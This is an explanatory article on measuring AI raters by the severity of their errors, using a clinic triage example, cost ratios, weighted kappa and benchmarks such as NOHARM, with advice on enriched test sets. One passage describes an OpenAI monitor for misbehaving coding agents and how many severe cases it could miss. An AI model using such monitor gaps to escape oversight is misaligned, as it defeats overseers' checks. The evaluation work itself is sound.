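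The study measured how often a judge rated the flawed copy below the accurate note, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Eight versions of an AI judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The proposed explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to point to. Severity made a modest difference, with the best version scoring 0.68 on critical omissions, 0.59 on supporting ones and 0.57 on peripheral ones. An overall score would have hidden the weakness on omissions, including critical ones.

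The AI detected omissions better when it listed the facts in the transcript, graded their severity, and then checked whether each one was in the note. Flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 40% of the critical omissions and 25% of all omissions, and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the accurate notes. Also flagging notes that lacked a supporting fact caught 59% of all omissions but wrongly flagged 36% of the accurate notes.

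The usefulness of this check therefore depends heavily on which facts graders classify as critical rather than supporting, which is where the physician and the models disagreed most. It also depends on the notes being checked. The critical-fact rule flagged 22% of 174 real scribe notes in which an earlier review had found no errors, though that review may have missed errors in some of them. The company designed the method itself, so an independent test would be valuable.

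### Letting a model grade severity

Models graded severity in several of these studies because experts are slow and expensive. Agreement between two models doesn't show that their grades resemble people's, and the evidence on that resemblance from image descriptions is not encouraging.

*Gradations of Error Severity in Automatic Image Descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Lu and colleagues, 2020) studied how people regard some mistakes in a description of a picture as worse than others. A 2025 experiment extended the method to language models, using descriptions with planted errors about a person's age or gender, or about the type or colour of their clothing. People judged errors of gender and colour highly severe. Most of the models gave low scores to descriptions with the wrong gender but disproportionately high scores to those with the wrong colour, apparently because they treated colour as a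 minor detail.

Only one model, Doubao, ranked the four types of error as people did, and it distinguished between them less clearly. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, matched people's scores most closely overall, so an evaluator who chose a severity grader by overall match would have picked a model that ranked the types of error differently from people. The overall match hid this difference, just as a high agreement rate can hide severe misjudgements later in the evaluation. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator should compare a model's grades with experts' for each type of error before relying on them.

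Suppose a model graded all 10,000 of the clinic's messages for severity and consistently underrated those that describe stroke symptoms in mild terms. Those messages would never enter the severe group, so the AI under test could miss every one without affecting its score for severe cases. The risk is greater if the grader and the AI under test are related, since they may underrate the same things. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, one of the two models that graded severity came from the same OpenAI family as the main AI judge.

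A grader also needs the context that determines how much harm an error would do. In the image experiment, people judged errors about the colour and type of clothing more harshly when they could see the picture. A model that grades a patient's message without the patient's medical history lacks context, as did people who read only the description.

### Handling disputed grades

Graders will still disagree about some items, and the usual solution is a fixed rule. The clinical-notes study took the lower grade whenever its two models gave different grades, which happened on 93 of 613 facts. This keeps doubtful items out of the severe group, some of which may be dangerous. When severe cases are rare, taking the higher grade can fill much of the severe group with doubtful items. If one member of the clinic's panel thought 1% of the 9,900 routine messages were emergencies, this rule would add 99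 messages to the original 100, and about half of the severe group would be borderline.

Clegg and colleagues suggest that low agreement between AI evaluators on a critical judgement should trigger a human review. This is sensible, but it can't catch errors that the evaluators share. In the physician's check on 20 facts, the two models had disagreed about eight, and the physician accepted the lower grade for seven. The physician disagreed with the models on five of the 12 facts they had agreed about. Reviewing only the disputed facts would therefore have found one of the six grades that the physician wanted to change. That could be chance, but experts should also check a random sample of undisputed grades, including low ones.

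The evaluator should also keep each grader's original grade and report the results with and without the disputed cases. Suppose the clinic's panel had been divided on 20 of its 100 emergencies. The AI would have caught between 50% and 75% of the undisputed 80, depending on how many of the disputed 20 it caught, and the second clinician would have caught between 94% and 100%. The clinician is clearly better at catching emergencies with or without the disputed cases, so the panel wouldn't need to settle them to reach that conclusion.

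## Weighting disagreements by their cost

The second clinician catches 35 more emergencies than the AI but raises 235 more false alarms. To decide whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, the clinic has to measure missed emergencies and false alarms on the same scale.

### The cost matrix and the break-even ratio

The usual tool is a *cost matrix*, a table with a cost for every combination of the correct label and the label that a rater chose. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the rule for using one: choose the label with the lowest expected cost, given how probable each correct label is. Only the relative costs matter here, so the clinic can count a false alarm as 1. The cost of a miss is then the *cost ratio*, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. With a cost ratio of 100, the matrix is:

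| | Panel says emergency | Panel says routine |
|---|---|---|
| Rater says emergency | 0 | 1 |
| Rater says routine | 100 | 0 |

If a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, the clinician's five misses and 595 false alarms give a weighted total of 5 × 100 + 595 = 1,095. The AI's 40 misses and 360 false alarms give 40 × 100 + 360 = 4,360. Over 10,000 messages, these totals average about 0.11 per message for the clinician and 0.44 for the AI. The AI's weighted total is about four times as high, although its agreement rate is two points higher.

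The number 100 is invented, and a clinic that relied on it would have to defend it against people who prefer 20 or 1,000. It can avoid most of that argument by working out the ratio at which the two raters are equally good. If r is the cost ratio, they cost the same when

5r + 595 = 40r + 360

r = (595 − 360) / (40 − 5) ≈ 6.7

Above this *break-even ratio* the clinician is better, and below it the AI is. People who think a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a false alarm can therefore agree on the clinician with people who think it is 1,000 times as bad. The ratio can also be expressed as working time. If each false alarm takes five minutes to deal with, choosing the clinician adds about 34 minutes of work for every additional emergency caught. Most clinics would accept that without needing to decide exactly how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm.

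Adding the rule that marks every message as routine makes the AI look worse still.

| Cost ratio | Clinician | AI | Everything marked routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 100 |
| 5 | 620 | 560 | 500 |
| 6.5 | 628 | 620 | 650 |
| 10 | 645 | 760 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,095 | 4,360 | 10,000 |

The AI has the lowest cost of the three only when the ratio is between 6 and 6.7. Below 6, the clinic would do better not to look for emergencies at all.

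The same calculation applies to the tornado dispute of the 1880s. Finley correctly forecast 28 tornadoes that a constant forecast of "no tornado" would have missed, but he also raised 72 false alarms. His forecasts were therefore worth having if a missed tornado was more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The Signal Corps stopped the forecasts because it believed they would do more harm than the tornadoes, so it presumably thought the ratio was lower.

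The break-even ratio is unreliable when the two raters miss nearly the same number of emergencies. If the AI had missed six, one more than the clinician, the ratio would be 235, and a seventh miss would halve it. If one rater had both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, there would be no break-even ratio, because that rater would be better however the two errors were weighted.

The break-even ratio also depends on how common emergencies are. As Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) explain, the choice that minimises expected cost depends on each class's cost multiplied by its frequency, so making emergencies a tenth as common has about the same effect as cutting the cost of each miss to a tenth. If one message in 1,000 were an emergency and both raters kept their error rates, the ratio would rise from 6.7 to about 68. An evaluator who measures the ratio on a test set with extra emergencies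 has to adjust it to the clinic's actual share of emergencies before using it.

Elkan's rule can be used to check whether people would act on a proposed ratio, r. A rater who minimises expected cost should mark a message as an emergency whenever the probability that it is one exceeds 1 / (1 + r). At a ratio of 100, that threshold is 1 in 101. An unread message has a 1 in 100 chance of being an emergency, which is slightly higher, so the clinic would have to treat every unread message as an emergency. Clinicians who find that absurd think the ratio is lower than 100, at least for the average emergency. They would still prefer the clinician to the AI as a rater, unless their ratio was below 6.7.

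The comparison applies only to the AI's current settings. If the AI produces a probability for each message, the clinic could lower the probability at which the AI raises an alarm, which would reduce misses but add false alarms. The clinic should try this before rejecting the AI, then test the new setting on fresh messages.

### Weighted kappa

Cohen's weighted kappa of 1968 brings costs into the correction for chance. In the form that *Analysis of the Weighted Kappa and Its Maximum with Markov Moves* uses, it is

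κw = 1 − (Σ uij × pij) / (Σ uij × pi × pj)

Here uij is the cost of a disagreement in which one rater chooses label i and the other chooses label j, pij is the share of items on which that happens, and pi and pj are the shares of items to which the raters give those labels. The numerator is the average cost of the disagreements that occurred, and the denominator is the average cost that chance would produce if both raters kept using each label as often as they do. When every disagreement has the same cost, the result is ordinary kappa.

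When a missed emergency is weighted 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, the clinician's errors have a total weight of 1,095. The clinician marks 9,310 messages as routine, so chance would put 93.1 of the 100 emergencies among them and produce 683.1 false alarms, for a total weight of 9,993. The clinician's weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1,095 / 9,993, or about 0.89. The AI's errors have a total weight of 4,360. Chance would produce 95.8 misses and 415.8 false alarms, for a total weight of 9,996, so the AI's weighted kappa is 1 − 4,360 / 9,996, or about 0.56. Their ordinary kappas are nearly equal, at 0.23 for the clinician and 0.22 for the AI.

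The separation comes from weighting a miss and a false alarm differently. Cohen pointed out that unequal weights for opposite errors make the measure suitable for testing validity. The clinic wants to test validity, because it treats the panel as right and checks the rater against it. When two raters have equal standing, there is no reason to weight one direction of disagreement more heavily.

However, weighted kappa doesn't always rank raters by cost. At a ratio of 3, the clinician's errors cost 610 and the AI's cost 480, yet the clinician has the higher weighted kappa (0.37 versus 0.32). The clinician uses the emergency label more often, so chance would produce more false alarms and a higher expected cost. Weighted kappa measures actual cost relative to that expected cost, so the same actual cost gives the clinician a higher kappa. An evaluator choosing between two raters should compare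 total costs and use weighted kappa only to measure how far each rater improves on chance.

Weighted kappa also depends strongly on how common a disease is, even when the test's accuracy and the costs stay fixed, according to *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio* (2024), a statistical paper on comparing two diagnostic tests. If emergencies fell to one message in 1,000, the clinician's weighted kappa would drop from 0.89 to 0.58 with no change in skill.

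### Linear and quadratic weights

Researchers who report a weighted kappa usually use one of two standard sets of weights rather than estimating how serious each disagreement is. On an ordered scale, linear weights count disagreements of one, two and three steps as 1, 2 and 3, while quadratic weights count them as 1, 4 and 9. With only two labels, every disagreement is one step, so both sets reduce to ordinary kappa and leave the clinician and the AI nearly tied.

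Adding more labels doesn't solve the problem, because both schemes weight a mistake only by how far apart the two labels are, while harm depends on which label is correct and on the direction of the mistake. Suppose the clinic sorted messages into "emergency", "today", "this week" and "no reply needed". Both schemes would give a weight of 1 to marking a heart attack as "today" and to marking a thank-you note as "this week". They would also give equal weight to marking the heart attack as "no reply needed" and marking the thank-you note as "emergency". Under quadratic weights, nine heart attacks marked "today" and left waiting for several hours would count as much as one thank-you note marked "emergency".

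*Inter-rater reliability of the QuIS*, a study of how observers rate the way hospital staff treat inpatients, addressed part of this problem. The researchers argued that a one-step disagreement is more serious at some points on the scale than at others, so they designed their own weights and recalculated kappa under several versions of them.

The choice of weights can change how good the same answers appear. When nurses in Belgium sorted practice cases by urgency, their agreement with the reference answers was 0.72 on unweighted kappa, 0.84 with linear weights and 0.92 with quadratic weights, according to *Evaluating implementation of the Emergency Severity Index in a Belgian hospital*. The weighted figures are higher because most of the disagreements were small on the scale, but a disagreement that is small on the scale can still lead to a patient's death.

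### NOHARM: weighting medical advice by harm

The medical benchmark NOHARM applies weights to a harder task, in which AI systems write advice rather than choose a label. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built it from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025). They chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and disguised the patients' details. Each case also has ten variants with extra or altered information that should not change the advice. The study has since been updated with models from 2026.

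For each case, the researchers listed the actions that a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, which came to 4,249 in all. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9 according to how far its benefits outweighed its harms. The ratings define two kinds of error:

- An action rated 7 to 9 should be in the advice. Leaving it out is a harm of *omission*, which is mild at 7, moderate at 8 and severe at 9.
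- An action rated 1 to 3 should not be. Recommending it is a harm of *commission*, which is mild at 3, moderate at 2 and severe at 1.
- Ratings of 4 to 6 mean that the action is uncertain, and neither choice counts as a harm.

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Otherwise it drops one grade.

An AI grader then matches each piece of advice to the list of actions. Mild errors get a weight of 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24. The main score, severity-weighted F1, is the harmonic mean of weighted recall and weighted precision, so it is low if either is low. Weighted recall is the share of appropriate actions that the advice included, and weighted precision is the share of its matched recommendations that were appropriate. Both count each action by its weight.

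The weights make a large difference to a single case. Suppose a patient needs one action whose omission would be severe, one whose omission would be moderate and two whose omission would be mild. Advice that omits only the first covers three of the four actions, but its weighted recall is 10/34, or 29%. Advice that includes only the first scores 24/34, or 71%.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system did better than giving no advice. The four clinical tools did better as a group than the best general models.

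The study also included a randomised trial in which 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They scored higher with access to AI, but still below the leading models working alone. The transcripts showed that they often left out appropriate actions the AI had suggested.

These results give a much better picture of danger than an agreement rate, but it isn't clear that the weights of 1:8:24 measure harm, because Wu and colleagues chose them without asking anyone whether a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. They tried many combinations of weights and measured how much the ranking of models changed between neighbouring combinations. They then chose the lowest weights for which the rankings had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.95, meaning that roughly one pair of models in 40 changed places.

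A stable ranking is still useful because it does not depend on choosing 24 rather than a slightly different number. But if the models that make the most severe errors also make the most mild ones, almost any weights will produce a stable ranking, so heavier weights could be just as stable. Choosing weights to match harm would require asking physicians how many mild harms they would accept to prevent one severe harm, or tracking patients' outcomes.

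The weights also magnify small differences between the physicians. Wu and colleagues report that the ratings were concordant for 95.5% of appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they count ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as concordant. Three physicians who gave those ratings to the same omission would be assigning it weights of 1, 8 and 24. The researchers acknowledge that judgements of severe harm are noisy and carry the most weight, which is why they required unanimity. That rule prevents one physician from dominating the score, but it also means that a single rating of 8 alongside two 9s reduces an action's weight from 24 to 8.

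This benchmark's AI grader passed the same kind of overall agreement check that the benchmark is meant to improve on. Its linear-weighted kappa with three physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 among the physicians themselves. Those figures pool 1,410 labels of all kinds, so they don't show whether the grader was as reliable on severe actions as on mild ones.

For the clinic, the share of cases with a potentially severe error would be more useful than the F1 score, because it doesn't depend on the weights and doesn't improve when a model covers more minor actions.

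### A severity-weighted error rate for text recognition

Evaluators can also weight each error individually. Nguyen and Zang (2026) do this in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* for software that reads text from images. The standard measure for such software is the character error rate (CER), the number of characters that must be changed, added or removed to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. Like the agreement rate, it counts minor and severe errors equally. Reading "strategically" as "strategicallv" is one error, and so is reading the agency name "AGFD" as "ACFD", but a reader will easily correct the first and has no way to notice the second.

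Nguyen and Zang's alternative, semCER, replaces the 1 for each error with a severity s between 0 and 1:

semCER = (s1 + s2 + … + sq) / m

where q is the number of errors and m is the length of the correct text. A language model rates each error in context on five levels, from 0 for a cosmetic change to 1 for text that reads perfectly and is false. The severity is the average of the levels, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each. If it puts 60% on the level worth 0.25 and 40% on the level worth 0.5, the severity is 0.35. One line in the study had six errors in 35 characters, an error rate of 17.1%. Their severities added up to only 1.90, so semCER was 5.4%.

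Readers of English, Vietnamese and Chinese rated samples of the same errors. When the errors were sorted by severity, the first 10% of the list contained 81% to 92% of the damage in the readers' own top 10%. The figure was 29% to 55% when the errors were sorted by how much each one adds to the ordinary error rate.

As a score for a whole text, though, semCER was no better than the normalised error rate, a much simpler measure that many benchmarks already use, which ignores spaces, punctuation and capital letters. The normalised rate correlated with readers' ratings of whole transcriptions at 0.93, 0.90 and 0.76 in the three languages; semCER's correlations were 0.89, 0.87 and 0.76. When Nguyen and Zang selected pairs of transcriptions that semCER and the plain error rate ranked differently, semCER matched readers' preferences more often than the normalised rate did in English and Chinese,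 but not in Vietnamese. They recommend keeping the normalised rate as the overall score and using severities to find the errors that matter. The clinic could do the same, and have a clinician read the AI's errors in order of severity whatever summary score it reports.

Severity in semCER means how hard an error is to notice and repair, which is only part of the harm it can do. A wrong name in a fairy tale can get the highest rating, while a garbled drug name may get a low one because the reader can see that something is wrong, even if nobody has time to look up the correct name. Nguyen and Zang say their tests with readers don't settle whether recoverability is the right thing to measure. A clinic that borrowed the design would need to replace semCER's five levels with levels of harm to the patient.

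### When a few errors dominate the score

Systems with similar error rates can differ in how many of their errors are severe. The preprint *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested this on 21 openly available language models. Each model answered 10,000 factual questions, and AI judges scored every answer in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication). Three people scored a sample of 519 answers to check the judges.

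Wang summarised each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log10 N = a − b × m

N is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, and the slope b describes how quickly errors become rarer with severity. If b is 1, each additional point of severity makes errors ten times rarer; if b is 0.5, only about three times. A low b means a heavy *tail*, with relatively many of the errors at the severe end. Using scores based on human consensus, Wang found that 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes, with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The AI judges' scores gave 31 such pairs.

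The slope is a poor guide to how often severe errors happen. Wang's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which were both wrong on about 59% of questions and had slopes of 0.66 and 1.12. DeepSeek's lower slope means it should have the heavier tail. But in the preprint's table of AI-judged scores, the two models had 4,261 and 4,260 errors per million questions at a severity of 3 or more, which is about 17 of the roughly 4,000 answers scored for each model. At a severity of 2.5 or more, DeepSeek had fewer errors than Ministral.

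The likely reason is that Wang chose a different starting point for each model's slope. In the full results, DeepSeek's slope covers errors from 0.5 upwards, while Ministral's covers only those from 2.5 upwards. When Ministral's slope also starts at 0.5, it is 0.53, which reverses the comparison.

Counting severe errors directly supports the main claim more firmly. Among pairs of models with similar error rates, 58 differed significantly in how many errors of severity 3 or more they made, after correcting for testing many pairs. For instance, Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama-3.1-8B were wrong on 59% and 61% of questions, but Llama made three times as many severe errors (9,750 per million against 3,252). The largest such gap in the table is about three and a half times, although Wang writes that models of matched accuracy differ tenfold at this level.

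Even these counts are uncertain, because in a pilot check the AI judges called many more answers severe than a person did. The slopes also failed several tests Wang had specified in advance. Slopes fitted on easy questions poorly predicted the number of severe errors on hard ones, and reducing the nine severity levels to five almost completely changed the ranking of models. Most evaluators use five levels or fewer, so they should report the number of errors at each level rather than a slope.

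Severe errors also make an average cost unstable. At a cost ratio of 100, the clinician's five misses are less than 1% of the 600 errors but account for 46% of the cost. Suppose the clinic tested the clinician on only 1,000 messages, ten of them emergencies. The clinician would have a 60% chance of catching all ten, for a cost of about 60. A single miss would raise the cost to about 160. The long-run average is 110, so one or two messages would determine whether the clinician looked nearly twice as good as that or substantially worse.

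Rarer and more serious errors make this worse. Suppose an error costs 10,000 and happens once in 10,000 messages, so it adds an average of 1 to the cost of each message. About nine in ten tests of 1,000 messages would contain no such error, giving an estimated average of zero. Most of the others would contain one, giving an estimate of 10. Most tests would therefore underestimate the cost, and an evaluator couldn't tell from the results.

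Increasing the cost ratio adds no information about severe cases. At a ratio of 1,000, misses would make up 89% of the clinician's total, so the result would depend almost entirely on 100 emergencies, however many routine messages the clinic added.

### Are the weights arbitrary?

An unweighted agreement rate sets the cost ratio at 1, which few people at the clinic would defend. People sometimes prefer it because choosing weights seems subjective, but a ratio of 1 is also a choice of weights. The standard alternatives, linear and quadratic weights, are no more objective. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, which covers ordered scales, says that researchers introduced them subjectively and ad hoc, although the resulting coefficients turned out to be easy to interpret.

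The better reply is that many decisions don't need exact weights. The clinic only has to decide whether its cost ratio is above or below 6.7. If its staff could only place the ratio somewhere between 3 and 12, the objection would be strong, because the evidence would not settle which rater was better. The clinic should then report that the question is unsettled instead of picking a ratio in the middle.

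One break-even ratio is not enough when there are more than two kinds of error. NOHARM's three grades require two ratios, and weighting omissions and commissions separately would require more. An evaluator can still calculate the result over a range of plausible weights and report where the ranking changes. Publishing the number of errors of each grade and direction helps even more, because readers can then apply their own weights. The clinic would need to publish only four numbers, the misses and false alarms of each rater.

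### Can enough small savings outweigh a death?

A more serious objection, and a sound one against averages, is that no number of correctly sorted routine messages should make up for a patient's death. If the clinic added 90,000 routine messages that nobody could get wrong, the AI's agreement rate would rise from 96.0% to 99.6% and its average cost per message would fall by 90%, although it would still miss the same 40 emergencies. The total cost would stay at 4,360, because correct labels count as zero. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting costs as totals or per emergency.

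When errors are totalled, fewer false alarms can make up for more misses. At a ratio of 100, an AI that missed 35 more emergencies than the clinician would have a better total if it raised more than 3,500 fewer false alarms. Anyone who rejects every such exchange would have to mark all 10,000 messages as emergencies. Compared with the clinician, that would catch five more emergencies and raise 9,305 more false alarms, or 1,861 for each additional emergency. At five minutes per false alarm, that is 155 hours of work for each additional emergency caught, and patients with real emergencies would wait in the same queue as everybody else. A clinic that declines to do this has accepted some limit on how many false alarms it will handle to avoid a miss.

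The objection is still right that a cost ratio leaves something out. Adding up costs treats the 5,000th false alarm as no worse than the first, although by then false alarms may be delaying urgent care. It also lets savings in staff time offset harm to patients, who might reasonably refuse that trade. The clinic can allow for this by setting a maximum number of misses and comparing costs only among the raters that stay within it. A maximum of ten would rule out the AI even at a cost ratio of 6.5, where its errors cost less than the clinician's.

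## Building a test set with enough severe cases

A clinic that sets a maximum number of missed emergencies has to be able to count them. That was easy in the invented example because the panel had labelled all 10,000 messages. A real clinic would probably pay experts to label a few hundred, and a random sample of that size would contain very few emergencies.

### What a random sample shows

A random sample of 500 messages contains about five emergencies, of which the AI would miss two on average. The usual 95% margin of error for a miss rate p measured on n emergencies is

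1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.4 and n = 5, the margin is about 43 percentage points. The formula is crude for so few cases, but an exact calculation also gives a wide range. An AI that missed two of five emergencies could have a true miss rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. With 200 emergencies, the margin falls to about 7 points.

| Emergencies in the test | Random messages needed to find them | Margin around a 40% miss rate |
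|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 43 points |
| 50 | 5,000 | 14 points |
| 200 | 20,000 | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 3 points |

A small sample can also hide the AI's missed emergencies. The AI misses four emergencies in every 1,000 messages, so about 13% of random samples of 500 messages would contain no misses. With one of those samples, the clinic would see an agreement rate of about 96% and no evidence that the AI misses emergencies.

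### The rule of three

Suppose an AI catches every emergency in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, and the number of emergencies in the test determines how far above. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of catching all n emergencies is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

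p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It works well when n is more than about 30. With only five emergencies, the exact limit is 45%, so an AI that caught all five could still miss nearly half of future emergencies.

To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the clinic needs to test about 300 emergencies and find no misses. It would have to label about 30,000 random messages to find that many emergencies, or 300,000 if only one message in 1,000 were an emergency.

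This test is also hard to pass. An AI with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would have a 78% chance of missing at least one of the 300. The clinic could allow one miss if it tested about 474 emergencies, or two if it tested about 630. The second clinician, who misses 5%, would almost certainly fail all of these tests, so a clinic that demands a miss rate below 1% is asking for more than its own staff achieve.

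The rule counts only independent cases, so repeating a case doesn't help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by the company's coding agents. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts it had labelled as severe, and the monitor flagged them as severe 97.6% of the time. The repeats show how consistent the monitor is, but even one that flagged all 21 transcripts every time could still miss 13% of severe cases. The clinic would similarly learn little about strokes from 300 rewordings of one message about chest pain.

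### Where to find severe cases

The alternative to a huge random sample is an *enriched test set*, which contains a higher proportion of severe cases than ordinary use would supply. The most realistic source of cases is real traffic, from which an evaluator can keep labelling cases until they fill a quota for each level of severity. The respiratory triage study in the next section uses this design.

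Finding enough emergencies to fill a quota of 200 by random sampling would still mean reading 20,000 messages, so evaluators are likely to search for candidates first. Suppose a keyword filter selects 1,000 of those messages, including 160 of the 200 emergencies. Like the guideline rules, the filter would miss emergencies described in unexpected words, so the panel should also read a random tenth of the other 19,000 messages. It would find about four of the 40 emergencies the filter missed and count each as ten. That estimate would be rough, but the panel would read only 2,900 messages, and the test set would still represent the emergencies that are hardest to find.

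A quota of single messages also leaves out danger that appears only over the course of a conversation. In a later post about its work on self-harm, OpenAI notes that the signals can be spread across several messages or buried in ordinary talk. If a patient mentions a new headache on Monday and blurred vision on Thursday, a panel might not call either message an emergency.

Incident records, such as complaints and near-miss reports, contain harm that actually happened, including kinds that no expert would have invented. They leave out harm that nobody noticed or traced back to a message. They also consist of cases that the existing process got wrong. If the clinic took all its emergencies from incidents in which a clinician had marked a message as routine, every emergency in the test would be one that a clinician had already missed, which would give the AI an unfair advantage over the clinicians.

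Experts can write cases about dangers too rare to turn up in any sample of practical size, but they tend to write what they learned from textbooks. Suppose the AI catches every emergency in which the patient describes the classic symptoms and misses the rest. In real traffic, 60 of the 100 emergencies are classic, so the AI catches 60% of them. If experts wrote a test set of 180 classic cases and 20 subtle ones, it would catch 90%. Experts could reduce this problem by rewriting real messages and keeping the patients' vagueness and spelling.

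Planted errors, like those in the study of AI-written clinical notes, are a good way to test an AI that checks other people's work. But they may be easier to spot than natural errors, and the test set will contain only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

None of these sources reliably supplies severe cases that nobody has thought of. Filters and experts select for known dangers, and incident records include a new danger only after it has hurt someone. A random sample of ordinary traffic includes unfamiliar cases roughly as often as they occur. If experts read 3,000 random messages and find no unfamiliar kind of emergency, the rule of three puts the share of such messages below 0.1%, with about 95% confidence. There could still be up to ten in every 10,000 messages, compared with 100 emergencies of familiar kinds. Every enriched test set should therefore include a random portion,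 and experts should check it for unfamiliar dangers as well as score it.

### Scoring an enriched set

Suppose the clinic collects 200 emergencies and 300 routine messages, and both raters make errors at the same rates as before.

| | Second clinician | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught (of 200) | 190 | 120 |
| Routine messages left as routine (of 300) | 282 | 289 |
| Raw agreement with the panel (of 500) | 94.4% | 81.8% |
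| Agreement reweighted to ordinary traffic | 94.0% | 96.0% |

The clinician now leads by more than 12 points on raw agreement, whereas the AI led by two in ordinary traffic. Neither rater has changed. The ranking reversed because emergencies make up 40% of the test set, far above the 6.4% at which the clinician overtakes the AI.

To recover the ordinary figures, the evaluator scores each *stratum*, or group of items of the same severity, separately, then applies the earlier formula for overall agreement with each stratum's share of real traffic:

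AI: 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 96.3% = 96.0%

Clinician: 0.01 × 95% + 0.99 × 94.0% = 94.0%

The same correction works on counts. The 200 test emergencies represent 100 in every 10,000 real messages, so each counts as half a message. The 300 routine messages represent 9,900, so each counts as 33. The AI's 80 misses and 11 false alarms become 40 misses and 363 false alarms, which almost exactly match the figures in the original example.

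An evaluator who skipped the reweighting would get the break-even cost ratio badly wrong. The raw test counts give (18 − 11) / (80 − 10), or 0.1, which would make the clinician the better choice even for someone who thought a false alarm five times as bad as a miss. After reweighting, the ratio is about 6.6, close to the 6.7 found earlier.

The share of alarms that are correct, known as the *positive predictive value*, also depends heavily on the mix of cases. On the enriched set, 120 of the AI's 131 alarms are correct, or 92%. In ordinary traffic, 60 of 420 would be correct, or 14%. *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis* gives a real example, an AI that reads X-rays of bone tumours. That AI's positive predictive value was 82.8% on the hospital's own images, 63.3% of which showed tumours that were not benign. It fell to 40.8% on outside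 images, 23.3% of which showed such tumours. The researchers attribute the drop to the lower prevalence.

Evaluators should publish both the score on each stratum and the reweighted figure. Readers who saw only the 81.8% might expect the AI to misjudge nearly one message in five in daily use. The 96.0% alone would hide 40 missed emergencies, as the clinic's original figure did. A hospital with a different share of emergencies can also use the stratum scores to calculate its own overall figure.

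The enriched set measures performance on emergencies much more precisely than overall agreement. The AI's reweighted agreement of 96.0% has a margin of error of about 2 points, nearly all of it from the 300 routine messages, and the clinician's figure has one of nearly 3 points. Chance could therefore easily explain the two-point difference between them, but not the 35-point difference on emergencies. A clinic that also wants a precise overall figure would need more routine messages, which are easy to find.

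Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, graded the strength of 21 studies and counted case enrichment as a limitation, along with having fewer than 20 cases of the condition being studied. Studies of rare conditions will often have to accept one of these limitations. Enrichment seems the better choice if the study reports each stratum separately, because reweighting can correct for the case mix but can't make up for having too few cases.

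### Making an AI's failures more common

When the AI writes text instead of sorting messages, evaluators can also sample its failures more efficiently. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes sampling from the original model but repeatedly shifting effort towards unfinished texts that look likely to end in the failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes sampling from an amplified version of the model, which fails more often. In one illustrative batch, 124 of 1,024 outputs were failures.

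One way to get back to the true rate is to reweight each failure by how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated failure rate = (1 / n) × Σ (original probability / amplified probability)

The sum covers only the outputs that failed, and n counts all outputs. If the original model was a hundredth as likely as the amplified model to write a particular failure, that failure counts as a hundredth of one. This is the clinic's reweighting applied to single items, and it has a similar weakness to the keyword filter, because a failure that the amplified model rarely writes probably won't appear in the batch, however often the original model produces it. The estimate is also unstable when a few failures account for most of the sum. The ALE method therefore uses it as a check on its main estimate, which assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line from the amplified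 model back to the original.

### OpenAI's tests on sensitive conversations

A difficult test set can differ greatly from ordinary traffic, where severe cases are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. At those rates, a reviewer would have to read about three million randomly chosen messages to find 300 with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 600,000 to find 300 with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

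Even the estimates of how common these conversations are depend on an imperfect detector. Suppose a detector caught 90% of the messages about psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged 0.1% of all others. If 100 in a million messages were about psychosis or mania, it would flag 90 of them correctly and about 1,000 other messages wrongly, so the number of flags would be about eleven times the true number. OpenAI makes the same point about tests for rare diseases, and a later section shows how to correct a rate measured by a faulty judge.

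OpenAI therefore also tested its models on more than 1,000 conversations in each of the three areas, selected because they were likely to produce bad responses. It warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". An automated grader scored how often each model complied with the company's rules.

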